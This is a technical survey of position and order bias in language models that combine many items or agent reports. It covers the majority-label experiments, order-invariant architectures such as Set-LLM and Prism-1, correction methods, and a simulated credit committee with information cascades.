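Each arrangement except the shuffle had 30 runs per model, so chance alone would put the best of seven arrangements perhaps 20 points above the worst. The measured gaps are much larger and have a consistent direction. Models were generally most accurate when the majority items came first. When those items came last or in the middle, accuracy was often lower than for a shuffled list. More than half of the models did worst with the majority in the middle, which resembles the "lost in the middle" effect that other researchers have found when a model has to retrieve one fact from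 a long text.

The smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, shows the bias most clearly. In additional runs on two of the tasks, it was always right when the majority items came first and almost never right when they came in the middle or last. It therefore nearly always reported the label of the items at the top of the list.

Shorter lists and clearer majorities reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 100 to 2,000 items and majorities from 55% to 90%, using one sample of items for each combination. Even with 100 items, accuracy was generally higher when the majority came first. As lists grew longer or majorities narrower, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the majority came first but fell when it came later.

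### Why random shuffles can miss the effect

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), found that order had almost no effect. The researchers asked sixteen models for exact counts or sums over up to 2,000 items. Every model's success rate fell below 20% for the longest lists, but shuffling the items hardly changed the rates.

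The two results are compatible because random shuffles of a long list resemble one another. In a shuffled list of 1,100 majority and 900 minority items, the first 200 items include 110 from the majority on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model that read only those 200 items would perform much the same after every shuffle. Detecting such a model requires lists whose first items differ from the rest. Testers should also check whether individual answers change, since the average success rate can stay the same while the model succeeds on different lists.

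Such lists are common. A shop may sort its reviews by rating. An orchestrator that appends reports as they arrive will also group them by answer if one answer is faster to reach than the other.

### Answers based on the top of the list

Four of the fifteen models returned detailed reasoning, and Chen and colleagues read all 222 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200.

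In one run, gpt-oss-120b had to decide whether people or places were more common in a list. The people were at positions 1 to 550 and 1,451 to 2,000, and the places were in between. The model listed the first 550 names, found that places began at position 551 and looked at a few more items. It then assumed that the remaining 1,450 were places and gave the wrong answer.

In another run, the labels alternated except for a block of 200 majority items in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the first 500 items, found that they alternated perfectly, checked about 100 at the end and reported a tie.

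Both models extrapolated from a sample. This works fairly well if the list is in random order. The majority among the first 200 items of a shuffled list matches the majority of the whole list about 92% of the time. If the 900 minority items come first, the two never match. An orchestrator that has to use a single prompt should shuffle the items first. The model may still make mistakes, but whoever ordered the list can no longer control its answer.

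Chen and colleagues also used a program to find which item numbers appeared in each trace. Of the 822 usable runs by these four models, 671 mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items. Only 30 mentioned all 2,000, and 29 of those gave the right answer. These counts are only indirect evidence, because a model can discuss a batch without listing its item numbers, and a written trace may not reflect everything that influenced the answer.

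For three models, the researchers also estimated each item's influence on the final choice by calculating how much small changes in the input would shift the model's preference between the two labels. Large parts of the middle had less influence than they would if all items counted equally. Items near the end had the most influence in the two Gemma models, and items near the beginning had the most in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This fits the differences in their accuracy, although on two other tasks Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a similar pattern of influence but its accuracy differed much less between arrangements.

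Chen and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt on three models, but none improved accuracy consistently, and gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. The first change was a warning that the model must process every item and not rely on a partial scan or an estimate. The second added advice to count in batches and add up the totals. For the third, the model wrote its own instructions before it saw the list.

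The self-written instructions lowered overall accuracy for all three models. In all 270 runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote instructions that asked for only the final answer and prohibited intermediate labels or calculations, which ruled out the item-by-item work the task required.

### How far the results apply

The output limit, including any reasoning, was 20,000 tokens, or ten per item. That is barely enough to write a number and a label for each, so the limit favored shortcuts. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a limit of 100,000 tokens. Unusable replies fell from 33.7% to 1.1%, and the share of all runs with a right answer rose from 50.0% to 73.3%.

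But among usable replies, accuracy barely changed, from 75.5% to 74.2%, and the gap between arrangements narrowed only from 62 to 50 points. The higher limit also raised the number of runs that mentioned every item from 18 to 117, but only 78% of those were right. For this model, the limit explains most of the missing answers but only a small part of the order effect. The researchers didn't test the other models with a higher limit.

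The models answered from a single prompt. Chen and colleagues don't describe giving them access to code or other tools, and mention tool-assisted processing only as a possible remedy. A few lines of code could count "the" in every tweet without a language model, but a model would still have to judge the sentiment of each review before code could count the results.

The experiments also covered a limited set of models. They took place around May 2026 and don't include the strongest models of that autumn. The only OpenAI models were gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 nano, and there were none from Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap, which suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to order. But a gap of 40 points is still far too large for an aggregator whose input can arrive in any order.

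The items also differ from the reports an orchestrator receives because they are short texts without labels, whereas a subagent usually states its conclusion. Explicit conclusions should make counting easier, so the gaps for subagent reports could be much smaller. Few orchestrators read 2,000 reports at once, so the tests with 100 items are the closest comparison.

Some evidence from software suggests that order matters for longer inputs too. *Order Matters!*, a study of fault localization, gave language models a list of methods (named blocks of code) and asked which one contained the fault. When the faulty method moved from first place to last, accuracy fell from 57% to 20% on Java projects and from 38% to about 3% on Python projects. The task requires finding one important item rather than weighing them all equally, but an orchestrator looking for a security flaw among many reports often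 has to do the same.

### Labelling each item separately and counting in code

An orchestrator can avoid the problem by having a language model label each item in a separate call, then counting the labels in code. In terms of Deep Sets, the language model is the encoder, which outputs 1 or 0 for each item, and the decoder checks whether the sum is more than half the number of items. An item's position can't influence its label, because each call contains only one item.

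Chen and colleagues kept only items that two of the models in their experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had both labelled correctly when given each item on its own. Counting those labels therefore gives the right majority for every list. When the two models read the lists whole, Qwen was right in only 75.5% of its usable replies and Gemini in 63.0%. Before the researchers removed the items that either model got wrong, each model had labelled at least 91% of the items correctly in every task.

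The method also tolerates many labelling errors. Suppose that a model labels each item correctly with probability 0.9. It should recognise 990 of the 1,100 majority items and mistake 90 of the 900 minority items for majority ones, so the expected count is

$$1{,}100\times0.9+900\times0.1=1{,}080.$$

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2{,}000\times0.9\times0.1}\approx13.4$. The result would be wrong only if the count fell to 1,000 or below, which is six standard deviations below the expected value. Chen and colleagues put the probability at about one in a billion. At an accuracy of 60%, the expected count would be 1,020 with a standard deviation of 22, and the majority would still be right about 81% of the time.

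The calculation depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose a model labels every negative review correctly but mislabels 20% of positive ones as negative. If 1,100 reviews are positive and 900 are negative, it labels 89% of them correctly but counts only about 880 as positive, so it almost always reports the wrong majority.

Known error rates make it possible to correct the count. Let $a$ be the share of positive items that the model labels positive and $b$ the share of negative items that it labels negative. If $m$ of the $n$ items are positive, the expected count is $c=ma+(n-m)(1-b)$, so

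$$m=\frac{c-n(1-b)}{a+b-1}.$$

In the example, this gives $880/0.8=1{,}100$, the true number. Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires a sample of items with known labels that resembles the rest of the list. Correlated errors are a problem here, as they are in votes among copies of one model, because a model that takes sarcastic praise literally will do so in every sarcastic review.

The main drawback is the number of calls. Reading 2,000 items takes 2,000 calls, each with its own copy of the instructions, although they can all run at the same time. Batches of 20 would reduce this to 100 calls, but an item's position in its batch could then matter. In their earlier study, Chen and colleagues found only a slight loss of accuracy between about 20 and 100 items, so small batches may be an acceptable compromise.

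Asking for a label for every item in one long prompt differs from labeling each item in a separate call. The earlier study also tried the single prompt, and the models' relative performance remained similar. With 2,000 items, nearly 30% of the replies were in a format the researchers' program couldn't read.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) also found that the main difficulty was finding the relevant passages and combining the information, rather than labelling. It tested models with questions about long collections of text, such as which label was most common or how the labels changed over time. Most models scored below 50% when the input was 128,000 tokens long. The paper notes that a system could answer many of these questions by labelling each item in a separate call and counting the labels, but the aim was to test how models cope when a user uploads a large file.

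They used a form of label-then-count themselves to find out why DeepSeek-R1 had scored below random guessing on part of the test. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made yes-or-no judgments about 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. In 26.6% of them, DeepSeek-R1 had debated whether the task was feasible.

### Reports that a program can't count

Counting requires items that a model can label one at a time. Bertsch and colleagues built the second part of their test from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons role-playing sessions, which don't meet this condition. One question might be how many spells a character cast. Players may discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened, so a program that labelled each line separately could count the same spell several times.

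Open-ended reports are also hard to combine because the most important finding may appear in only one of them. Suppose nineteen subagents find no security flaw and the twentieth describes an input that crashes the program. A majority vote would report no flaw, even though a reproducible crash settles the question. Two reports may also describe the same flaw in different words, or different flaws in similar words. The aggregator therefore has to compare the reports' contents, which for now usually means having a language model read them in some order.

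An orchestrator can shorten the input by merging similar reports first. In the system Guan and colleagues propose, a small language model condenses two similar messages into one, which replaces the later message. In one of their examples, a "critic" and a "historian" both chose answer B. The merged message gives this answer once, and only its heading, which names both roles, shows the next model that there were two votes.

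Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, measured how the order of input articles affects summaries. Ma divided 120 news articles about abortion into 40 groups of three. Each group contained one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each group, 240 in all.

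Ma then compared each overview with its three source articles using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and can recognise paraphrases. Scores were 0.02 to 0.04 higher for an article in first place than for the same kind of article in second or third place. Second and third place didn't differ significantly. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones.

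Two other measures showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests: ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and SummaC, which checks whether the source supports the summary's statements. Ma suggests that the model adopts the framing and vocabulary of the first article without copying its sentences. This would explain the pattern, but the experiment didn't measure framing directly. The statistical test pooled the scores from all 40 groups instead of comparing each article with itself in different positions, so it may have missed small effects.

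This is much weaker evidence than the results on majority labels. It comes from one model and one topic, and a small difference in BERTScore doesn't show that a reader would form a different opinion. But this kind of bias is harder to detect, because a summary has no single right answer to check it against. An orchestrator that always lists its subagents in the same order would give the first one the same small advantage every time. Changing the order between requests would spread the advantage among the subagents, but each summary would still slightly favor whichever one came first.

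## Set-LLM: a language model changed so that order cannot matter

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the model itself so that every order of the same items gives the same output, rather than shuffling the reports to spread out position bias. It alters the two components through which order enters a language model.

### Position encodings and the causal mask

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector. Each layer updates these vectors with an attention step like the Set Transformer's. On its own, this step would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike.

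Position encodings supply the missing word order by numbering the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on. An absolute encoding builds this number into the token's vector, while a relative encoding makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are.

The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models that write from left to right need it during training, because otherwise they could copy the next word instead of predicting it. But the mask also reveals order. In a list of three reports, the vectors for the third report contain information about the first two, while those for the first contain nothing about the others. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a model can reconstruct the whole input order from the mask alone, so removing the position numbers isn't enough to hide the order.

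Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the two components separately. They gave LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, 75 four-option questions with the options in all 24 orders. The unmodified model chose the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. This share fell to 20% when they tied only the position numbers to each option's content instead of its place, and to 27% when they did so only for the mask. Changing both raised it to 96%. Either change alone probably reduced consistency because the position numbers then implied one order and the mask another.

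### Four changes to the model

Suppose an orchestrator asks "Is it safe", adds the reports "no flaw found" and "overflow possible", and ends the prompt with "Answer". For simplicity, let each word be one token. An ordinary model numbers the tokens consecutively, so the numbers a report's tokens get depend on where the report appears in the prompt.

| Words | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, reports swapped | Set-LLM, either order |
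|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| no flaw found | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 |
| overflow possible | 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Egressy and Stühmer first remove the consecutive positions, then remove the causal mask from the prompt so that all its tokens can attend to each other. The tokens that the model writes can still attend only backwards. These two changes make the model order-invariant, but they also erase the order of words within each report.

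The third change restores word order by numbering every report from the same starting position, as in the last column of the table. After the reports, the numbering skips ahead by their total length, which is the same in any order.

Shared positions create a new problem, which Egressy and Stühmer illustrate with two people's opinions of Paris and London. In simplified form, one input contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and the other contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". In both inputs, the city comes first in each statement and the opinion last, so the model receives the same words with the same position numbers. Because every token attends to every other, the model must give the same output for both. A model that read reports this way couldn't tell which of two files a subagent had called unsafe.

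The fourth change therefore blocks attention between different items of the same set. In the first input, "great" can attend to "Paris" but not to "London", and in the second it is the other way round, so the two inputs now produce different vectors.

In the security example, "flaw" can attend to "no", "found" and the words outside the reports, but not to "overflow possible". "Answer" and the question words can attend to everything. Information therefore still passes between reports indirectly, reaching the question words in one layer and the other report in the next.

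The guarantee holds only if each item's text stays the same when the item moves. A heading such as "Report 1" would make order matter again, because the number depends on the report's place in the list. Egressy and Stühmer removed such numbering from their test questions. A subagent's name moves with its report, so a model that reads names would still be order-invariant, though not anonymous.

### Why the output stays the same

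The proof shows that reordering the reports only reorders the rows of the calculation. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per token, and let $P$ be the permutation matrix that moves whole reports to new places. The position numbers don't change, so the new input is $PX$. The attention scores are

$$Z=\frac{XW_Q(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt d},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is a fixed scale. Replacing $X$ with $PX$ turns $Z$ into $PZP^\top$, which contains the same scores in rearranged rows and columns.

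The mask changes in the same way, because two tokens from one report are still in one report after the move, and two tokens from different reports are still in different ones. The attention weights $A$, which the model computes from the scores and the mask, therefore become $PAP^\top$. With a third learned matrix $W_V$, the output of the attention step is

$$(PAP^\top)(PX)W_V=P(AXW_V),$$

since $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. Each token gets the same vector as before, in its new row, so the step is equivariant. The other operations in a layer process each token separately and preserve this property.

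The model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector for "Answer", which never moved. That vector is therefore the same for both orders, and the same argument applies to every later word of the reply.

### Accuracy in average and worst-case order

Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four multiple-choice datasets: PIQA (everyday physical tasks, two options per question), SIQA (social situations, three options), ARC-Challenge (science questions, four options) and CommonsenseQA (five options). They trained both the ordinary and the adapted models on about 10,000 general instructions and then separately on each dataset.

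The researchers measured average accuracy over all orders of the options, except on CommonsenseQA, where they used 24 of the 120 orders. For worst-case accuracy, a question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested. They also ran the ordinary model in every tested order and took a majority vote of its answers. The table shows the mean percentage over the four datasets.

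| Base model | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | Ordinary, vote over orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.9 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 73.1 | 59.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.0 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.7 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 |

The worst order lowered the ordinary models' accuracy by 9 to 15 points. The largest drop was on ARC-Challenge, where Llama 3.2 1B averaged 53.6% but scored only 21.9% in the worst order. Picking one option at random for each question and keeping it in every order would score 25%. Set-LLM scored 59.3% with the same base model.

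Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary model's average in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and more accurate than the vote in 16. Three of its four losses to the vote were on ARC-Challenge, with the three largest models. Its advantage was smallest for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these results don't show that Set-LLM would make much larger models more accurate.

In tests on ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2B scored 32.1% with neither positions nor a causal mask. Shared positions raised this to 51.3%, and blocking attention between options raised it to 57.8%. None of these versions had general instruction training. Adding it raised Set-LLM's score by another 7.3 points, but raised the ordinary model's average by only 1.1. Set-LLM needs this extra training because its original weights were trained with consecutive positions and a causal mask.

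Once trained, Set-LLM takes about as long to run as the ordinary model. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 seconds with the ordinary model and 8,621 seconds with the vote over orders.

### Rounding errors and untested uses

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, so adding it twice changes nothing. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Reordering the reports can change the order of such additions, and the differences grow from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained in a 16-bit format but tested in 32-bit, where they found no inconsistencies. Each run needs more computing resources at the higher precision.

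Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of precision in a similar design. In 16-bit arithmetic, the modified LLaVA gave the same answer in all 24 orders for 93% of the 75 questions. In 32-bit arithmetic, it did so for all of them. Keeping 16 bits but always performing the attention calculations in the same order worked equally well. The unmodified model gave consistent answers for only 47–49% of the questions, whichever precision or calculation order they used, so rounding explained only a small part of its sensitivity to order.

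Multiple-choice options are short, and exactly one is right. Egressy and Stühmer didn't test Set-LLM on long agent reports, which may contradict each other or each contain part of the answer. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method, Set-Based Prompting, became less accurate as passages were added. It also uses shared positions and blocked attention but needs no training. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions from a list of passages, only one of which was relevant. With Set-Based Prompting, it was right 42.5% of the time with 10 passages, 26.3% with 20 and 14.1% with 30, wherever the relevant passage was. The unmodified model scored between 50% and 56%. Training might prevent this decline, but we can't tell from Set-LLM's results on two to five short options.

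Some sets also contain items that depend on order. Yoon and colleagues give the example of "None of the above", which makes sense only as the last option. A subagent's report that begins "I agree with the previous report" has the same problem.

### Successors that score each option separately

Several models from 2026 keep the causal mask within each option, so they process its words from left to right, as in their original training. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) starts every option at the same position and lets it attend only to itself and the shared question. Unlike in Set-LLM, the question can't attend to the options, so no information passes between options, even indirectly. A final step compares the options' scores.

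Amit trained three small models with and without these changes. Reordering the options changed 8.3%, 18.2% and 7.2% of the ordinary models' predictions, but only 0.1%, 1.2% and 0.7% of the modified models'. Accuracy on the test questions rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, although Amit trained each version only once. For the smallest model, blocking attention alone reduced the share of changed predictions from 8.3% to 3.8%. Sharing positions alone increased it to 12.2%, because later options could still attend to earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues also found that the positions and mask have to change together.

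*Prism-1*, by Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses much the same design and adds a second requirement, that a new option mustn't change the relative odds of the existing ones. The model estimates the probability $p_k$ that option $k$ is right, judging it on its own, and combines the estimates as

$$P(k)=\frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/(1-p_j)}.$$

If two options have $p=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, their odds are 9 and 1, so they receive 90% and 10% of the probability. Adding a third option with $p=0.5$ changes these shares to 82% and 9%, but the first option is still nine times as probable as the second.

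Teng and colleagues also built their own version of Set-LLM and trained it on the same 9,100 questions. Prism-1 was more accurate than this version by 4.0 points with one base model and 5.9 with another. They conclude that the difference comes mainly from how Prism-1 processes each option. Compared with an ordinary multiple-choice prompt after the same training, Prism-1 was 0.9 points less accurate with the first model and level with the second. Shuffling the options once still changed about 7% of the answers from the ordinary prompt, but none of Prism-1's.

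Scoring each option alone works well for choosing among tools or actions, but less well for combining evidence, because one report's score can't rise when another report confirms it. Amit also notes that ordinary attention can help when the right choice depends on comparing the options directly.

Cheng and colleagues tested models with and without attention between items, using an image and a question that could swap places. With Qwen2.5-VL on one dataset, accuracy was 79.9% with this attention and 56.5% without it. Reading each item left to right also solves the problem with "great" and "awful". In the first input, "Paris" can attend to "awful" in the other statement but not to "great", which comes later in its own. In the second, it can attend to "great" but not to "awful". Items can therefore share positions and still attend to each other freely, as long as each keeps its internal order.

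### Asking in several orders

All these designs require access to the model's weights and code, which an orchestrator doesn't have when the model is rented. Three other methods leave the architecture unchanged, and only the last needs access to the weights.

| Method | Same answer in every order? | Model runs for $k$ reports | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-LLM | Yes, with enough precision | 1 | Yes |
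| Vote over all orders | Yes, apart from ties | $k!$ | No |
| Vote over $m$ sampled orders | Not guaranteed | $m$ | No |
| Averaging both orders of a pair | Yes | 2 | No |
| Fixed sorting | Yes | 1 | No |
| Training for consistency | Not guaranteed | 1 | Yes |

A vote over all orders works like Janossy pooling and becomes impractical just as quickly, since ten reports need more than 3.6 million runs. If the vote uses only a random sample of orders, its result depends partly on chance. For example, if 70% of all orders lead to "yes", a majority of nine random orders will lead to "yes" about 90% of the time.

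Rotating the list needs only $k$ runs, but it doesn't cover every order. The rotations of (A, B, C) are (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B). If the reports arrive as (A, C, B), rotation produces the other three orders, so the average can differ. Teng and colleagues found that shuffling the list still changed 2.3–3.0% of answers when they averaged over rotations.

A judge that compares two answers needs just two runs. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, calculate how strongly a model prefers the first answer in each run. Let $\delta_{XY}$ be the log-odds that it chooses X when X comes first, and $\delta_{YX}$ the log-odds that it chooses Y when Y comes first. Their score for X is

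$$s=\frac{\delta_{XY}-\delta_{YX}}2.$$

Suppose the model's real preference for X is 0.5, but first place adds 1.0 to either answer. In the first run, X comes first and gets 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. In the second, Y comes first and gets −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. The model therefore chooses whichever answer comes first, and comparing only the two choices would give a tie. The formula gives $(1.5-0.5)/2=0.5$, which recovers the preference for X and corresponds to a probability of 62%.

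Swapping X and Y always reverses the sign of $s$, so the preferred answer never depends on their order. But the bias cancels completely only if being first affects both answers equally. If being first adds 1.0 to a confident answer but only 0.2 to a cautious one, half of the difference, 0.4, remains in the score.

The direction of the bias varies between models, so no single correction would work for all of them. Zeng and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B strongly favoured the first of two passages, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B strongly favoured the second, and GPT-4 was nearly neutral. Showing the models an example of the same pair in both orders made most of them more neutral, but gave GPT-4 a strong preference for the first passage.

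Even if a judge decides each pair consistently, it may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A sorting program's result can then depend on the order in which it makes the comparisons. Without corrections for position bias, reversing the initial list lowered a ranking-quality score for Llama 3 8B from 65 to 42 with one sorting method and from 68 to 66 with another. An orchestrator can avoid this dependence by comparing every pair in both orders and counting wins, which takes 90 runs for ten reports.

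### Sorting the reports first

A program can sort the reports alphabetically before the model reads them. Every arrangement then produces the same prompt, so one run is enough. According to *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025), the causal mask prevents the model from learning to restore a standard order itself, so the program has to do the sorting.

Sorting keeps the order constant but doesn't remove the model's bias towards certain positions. Teng and colleagues compared options sorted from A to Z with the same options sorted from Z to A. Accuracy was equal, but 7.2% of the answers changed with one model and 8.5% with the other. Alphabetical sorting can also favour one conclusion. If every report begins with its verdict, "No flaw" always comes before "Yes, there is a flaw", so a model that favours early reports will lean towards "no" every time.

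In *RoToR*, Yoon and colleagues build a fixed order into the model's position numbers. Suppose the reports sort into the order A, B, C. Tokens in each report get positions as if that report came last, so tokens in A use the order B, C, A and tokens in B use C, A, B. The text after the reports always uses A, B, C. Tokens in each report can therefore attend to all the other reports, and the model needs no further training.

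On the task with one relevant passage among 30, Llama 3.1 8B was right 51.5–55.6% of the time without RoToR, depending on that passage's position. RoToR raised this to 59.0–59.5% with alphabetical sorting, 57.4–58.2% with reverse alphabetical sorting and 60.7–60.9% with sorting by relevance. The choice of sorting rule therefore still affected accuracy, although less than using RoToR did. With 20 passages and alphabetical sorting, accuracy varied by 1.8 points with the position of the relevant passage, so the implementation may not have been perfectly invariant to order.

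RoToR did less well on the MMLU knowledge test, where Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.8% across different orders with RoToR and 65.5% without it. Yoon and colleagues suggest running both versions and using the more confident answer, after adding a bonus to the ordinary model's confidence. This raised the average to 65.7%, but the combined system's answer can still depend on the order of the options, because the ordinary model's answer can.

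### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also train an unmodified model on the same questions in many orders. This usually reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it. In tests by Teng and colleagues, shuffling the options once still changed about 6% of the answers after three rounds of training on shuffled options.

*Towards Order Fairness*, by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), introduces a reinforcement learning method called Dual Group Advantage Optimization. It presents each question in eight orders and gives a reward $R$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\bar R$ be the average reward for a question over its eight orders, and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. The training signal for each answer is

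$$\alpha(\bar R-b)+(1-\alpha)(R-\bar R).$$

The first part favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. Chu and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ in their experiments, which cancels $\bar R$ and reduces the signal to $(R-b)/2$. Every right answer in a batch then gets the same credit, whether or not the model was right in the other orders. The method still encourages consistency, since a model that is right in every order is also consistent, but it doesn't reward consistency separately.

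Chu and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on five datasets. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 cases, by up to 3.8 points. They also measured the share of the eight orders that led to the most common answer. This share rose in 14 cases, but often by less than one point. The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B on a question-answering task, from 81.2% to 84.7%, or from about 6.5 to 6.8 of the eight orders.

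Fine-tuning on the correct answers to reordered copies of each question often produced more consistent models than the new method, but it lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 cases. On one set of mathematics problems, it raised Llama's consistency from 70% to 77% but lowered its accuracy from 15% to 10%, so the model was repeating the same wrong answers more often.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that always answers "yes" when asked whether a piece of code has a security flaw is order-invariant, but if one piece in ten has a flaw, it is right only 10% of the time. Order-invariance makes worst-case accuracy equal to average accuracy without raising the average. Developers who compare these methods should therefore count how many questions a model gets right in every order, as Egressy and Stühmer did, and not just how often its answer stays the same.

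## A credit committee of agents that speak in turn

Set-LLM and similar designs make the order of a finished list of reports irrelevant. They don't help when each agent reads the earlier reports before writing its own, because the order then changes what the reports contain. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, using a simulated committee that approves or denies loans. Interaction topology is which agents see whose output, in what order, and how the outputs become one decision. They argue that this structure determines whether a committee is safe and fair, and that the size and training of its models matter much less.

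### Four roles and 5,760 applications

The applicants are artificial. A program generated 5,760 applications, one for every combination of five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages, two loan amounts and twelve names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

One language model plays all four roles, each with fixed instructions. The Consumer Advocate prioritizes the borrower's welfare, and the Data Scientist relies on figures such as the credit score. The Regulator emphasizes applying the same criteria to everyone, and the Risk Manager leans towards denial in doubtful cases. Each agent returns a decision, a confidence score and a short rationale, plus an interest rate if it approves the loan.

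In the chain, the first agent reads only the application. Each later agent also reads everything the earlier agents wrote, and the last agent's decision is final. The four roles can speak in 24 orders. Bajaj and colleagues ran all 24 with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, and eight with Qwen 2.5 72B. In the parallel design, each agent reads only the application, and a judge running on the same model makes a decision from their four reports.

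### The same applicants in a different speaking order

The table shows the percentage of applications that the chain approved.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest | Highest | Gap (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 | 8.4 |

The smallest model approved about 3,400 more applicants under the most lenient speaking order than under the strictest, and Llama 70B approved 1,250 more. Sampling noise would move a rate based on 5,760 applications by less than a percentage point. The smallest model tended to approve more applicants when the Consumer Advocate or the Data Scientist spoke first than when the Risk Manager or the Regulator did.

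Bajaj and colleagues give other figures for these runs. A chart for the small model shows how often each role approved at each place in the chain. Its highest value, 97.8%, probably belongs to an agent whose decision a later agent could still change. The main text gives a range of 67% to above 95% for small models and a spread of 14 points for large ones, but neither matches the detailed results. The paper reports a standard deviation of 19 points, but it could not exceed 17 if only one of the 24 orders had approved fewer than 67% of applicants. The figures in the table above are therefore the ones to use.

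The experiment doesn't assume a single correct lending rule, so a high approval rate isn't an error in itself. But if each application has a right answer, then at least one of the two speaking orders leads to a wrong decision on each of the 3,400 applications where their results differ.

### What near-total agreement means

Agents on the small model agreed about 90% of the time, and their rate of "error correction", which the paper doesn't define, was about 20%. With the large models, agreement exceeded 99.9% and correction was below 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues call this an information cascade, in which the first agent's decision passes down the chain unchanged.

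High agreement alone doesn't prove that. All four agents read the same application and run on the same model, whose copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they might have agreed just as often without seeing each other's reports. In the parallel runs the same roles judge separately, so their agreement rate could settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

The gap in approval rates between speaking orders is better evidence. If the first decision nearly always stands, the committee's approval rate is the first speaker's own rate. That speaker has read only the application, so Llama 70B's 21.7-point gap must already exist between two of the roles when they judge alone. Those two roles would then disagree on at least 21.7% of applications, so 99.9% agreement in the chain would mean that later speakers gave way.

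Bajaj and colleagues write, however, that the roles' separate approval rates are much closer together than the results of the chain. They give no figures, and for the large models their claim is hard to reconcile with near-total agreement. If the agreement figure is right, the chain works like the rule that returns the first report, and three of the four agents add almost nothing.

An agent's wording can also influence the agents that follow. When an earlier agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", Risk Managers later in the chain often treated the phrase as a warning. Denials were 23% higher than when the same data was presented in neutral language.

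### How careful agents can lock in a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents an economic model of how a group can settle on a wrong answer even though every member reasons correctly. Banerjee published a similar model the same year. Agents choose in turn, and each has some private evidence and sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

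Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right and that each agent's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others'. The first agent follows its evidence. If the second agent's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out. Assume that an undecided agent follows its own evidence. The second agent's choice then reveals its evidence, just as the first agent's did.

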